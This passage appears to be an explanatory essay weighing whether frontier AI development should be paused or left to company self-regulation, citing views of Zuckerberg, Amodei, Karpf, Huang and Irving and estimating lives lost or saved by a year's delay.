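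Mark Zuckerberg argued that each lab should set its own pace, because companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. Liability works for ordinary accidents, but a company can't pay more than it is worth. Anthropic could perhaps cover the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears from a takeover of the internet. No one could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity, so the threat of lawsuits gives companies too little reason to prevent one.

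Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but distrusts Amodei, who proposes slowing it, because his company was winning and about to sell shares to the public, and a slower race helps whoever is in front. Karpf also denies that any particular AI future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable to build. Amodei has since said that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, which partly answers Karpf's complaint.

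Jensen Huang dismissed a pause because he thinks more powerful systems are essential to the technology's progress. Delay does have a downside, which Amodei feels personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths. But more than eight billion people are alive, so lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save over 80 million lives on average. By that count, a year's delay would save more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.07 percentage points. It would not if it merely let a less careful developer build powerful AI first.

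Irving also thinks that a pause would do less harm than Huang suggests. Companies have barely learned to use the models they already have, and he expects those models to keep adding to economic growth for years even if all new training stopped.
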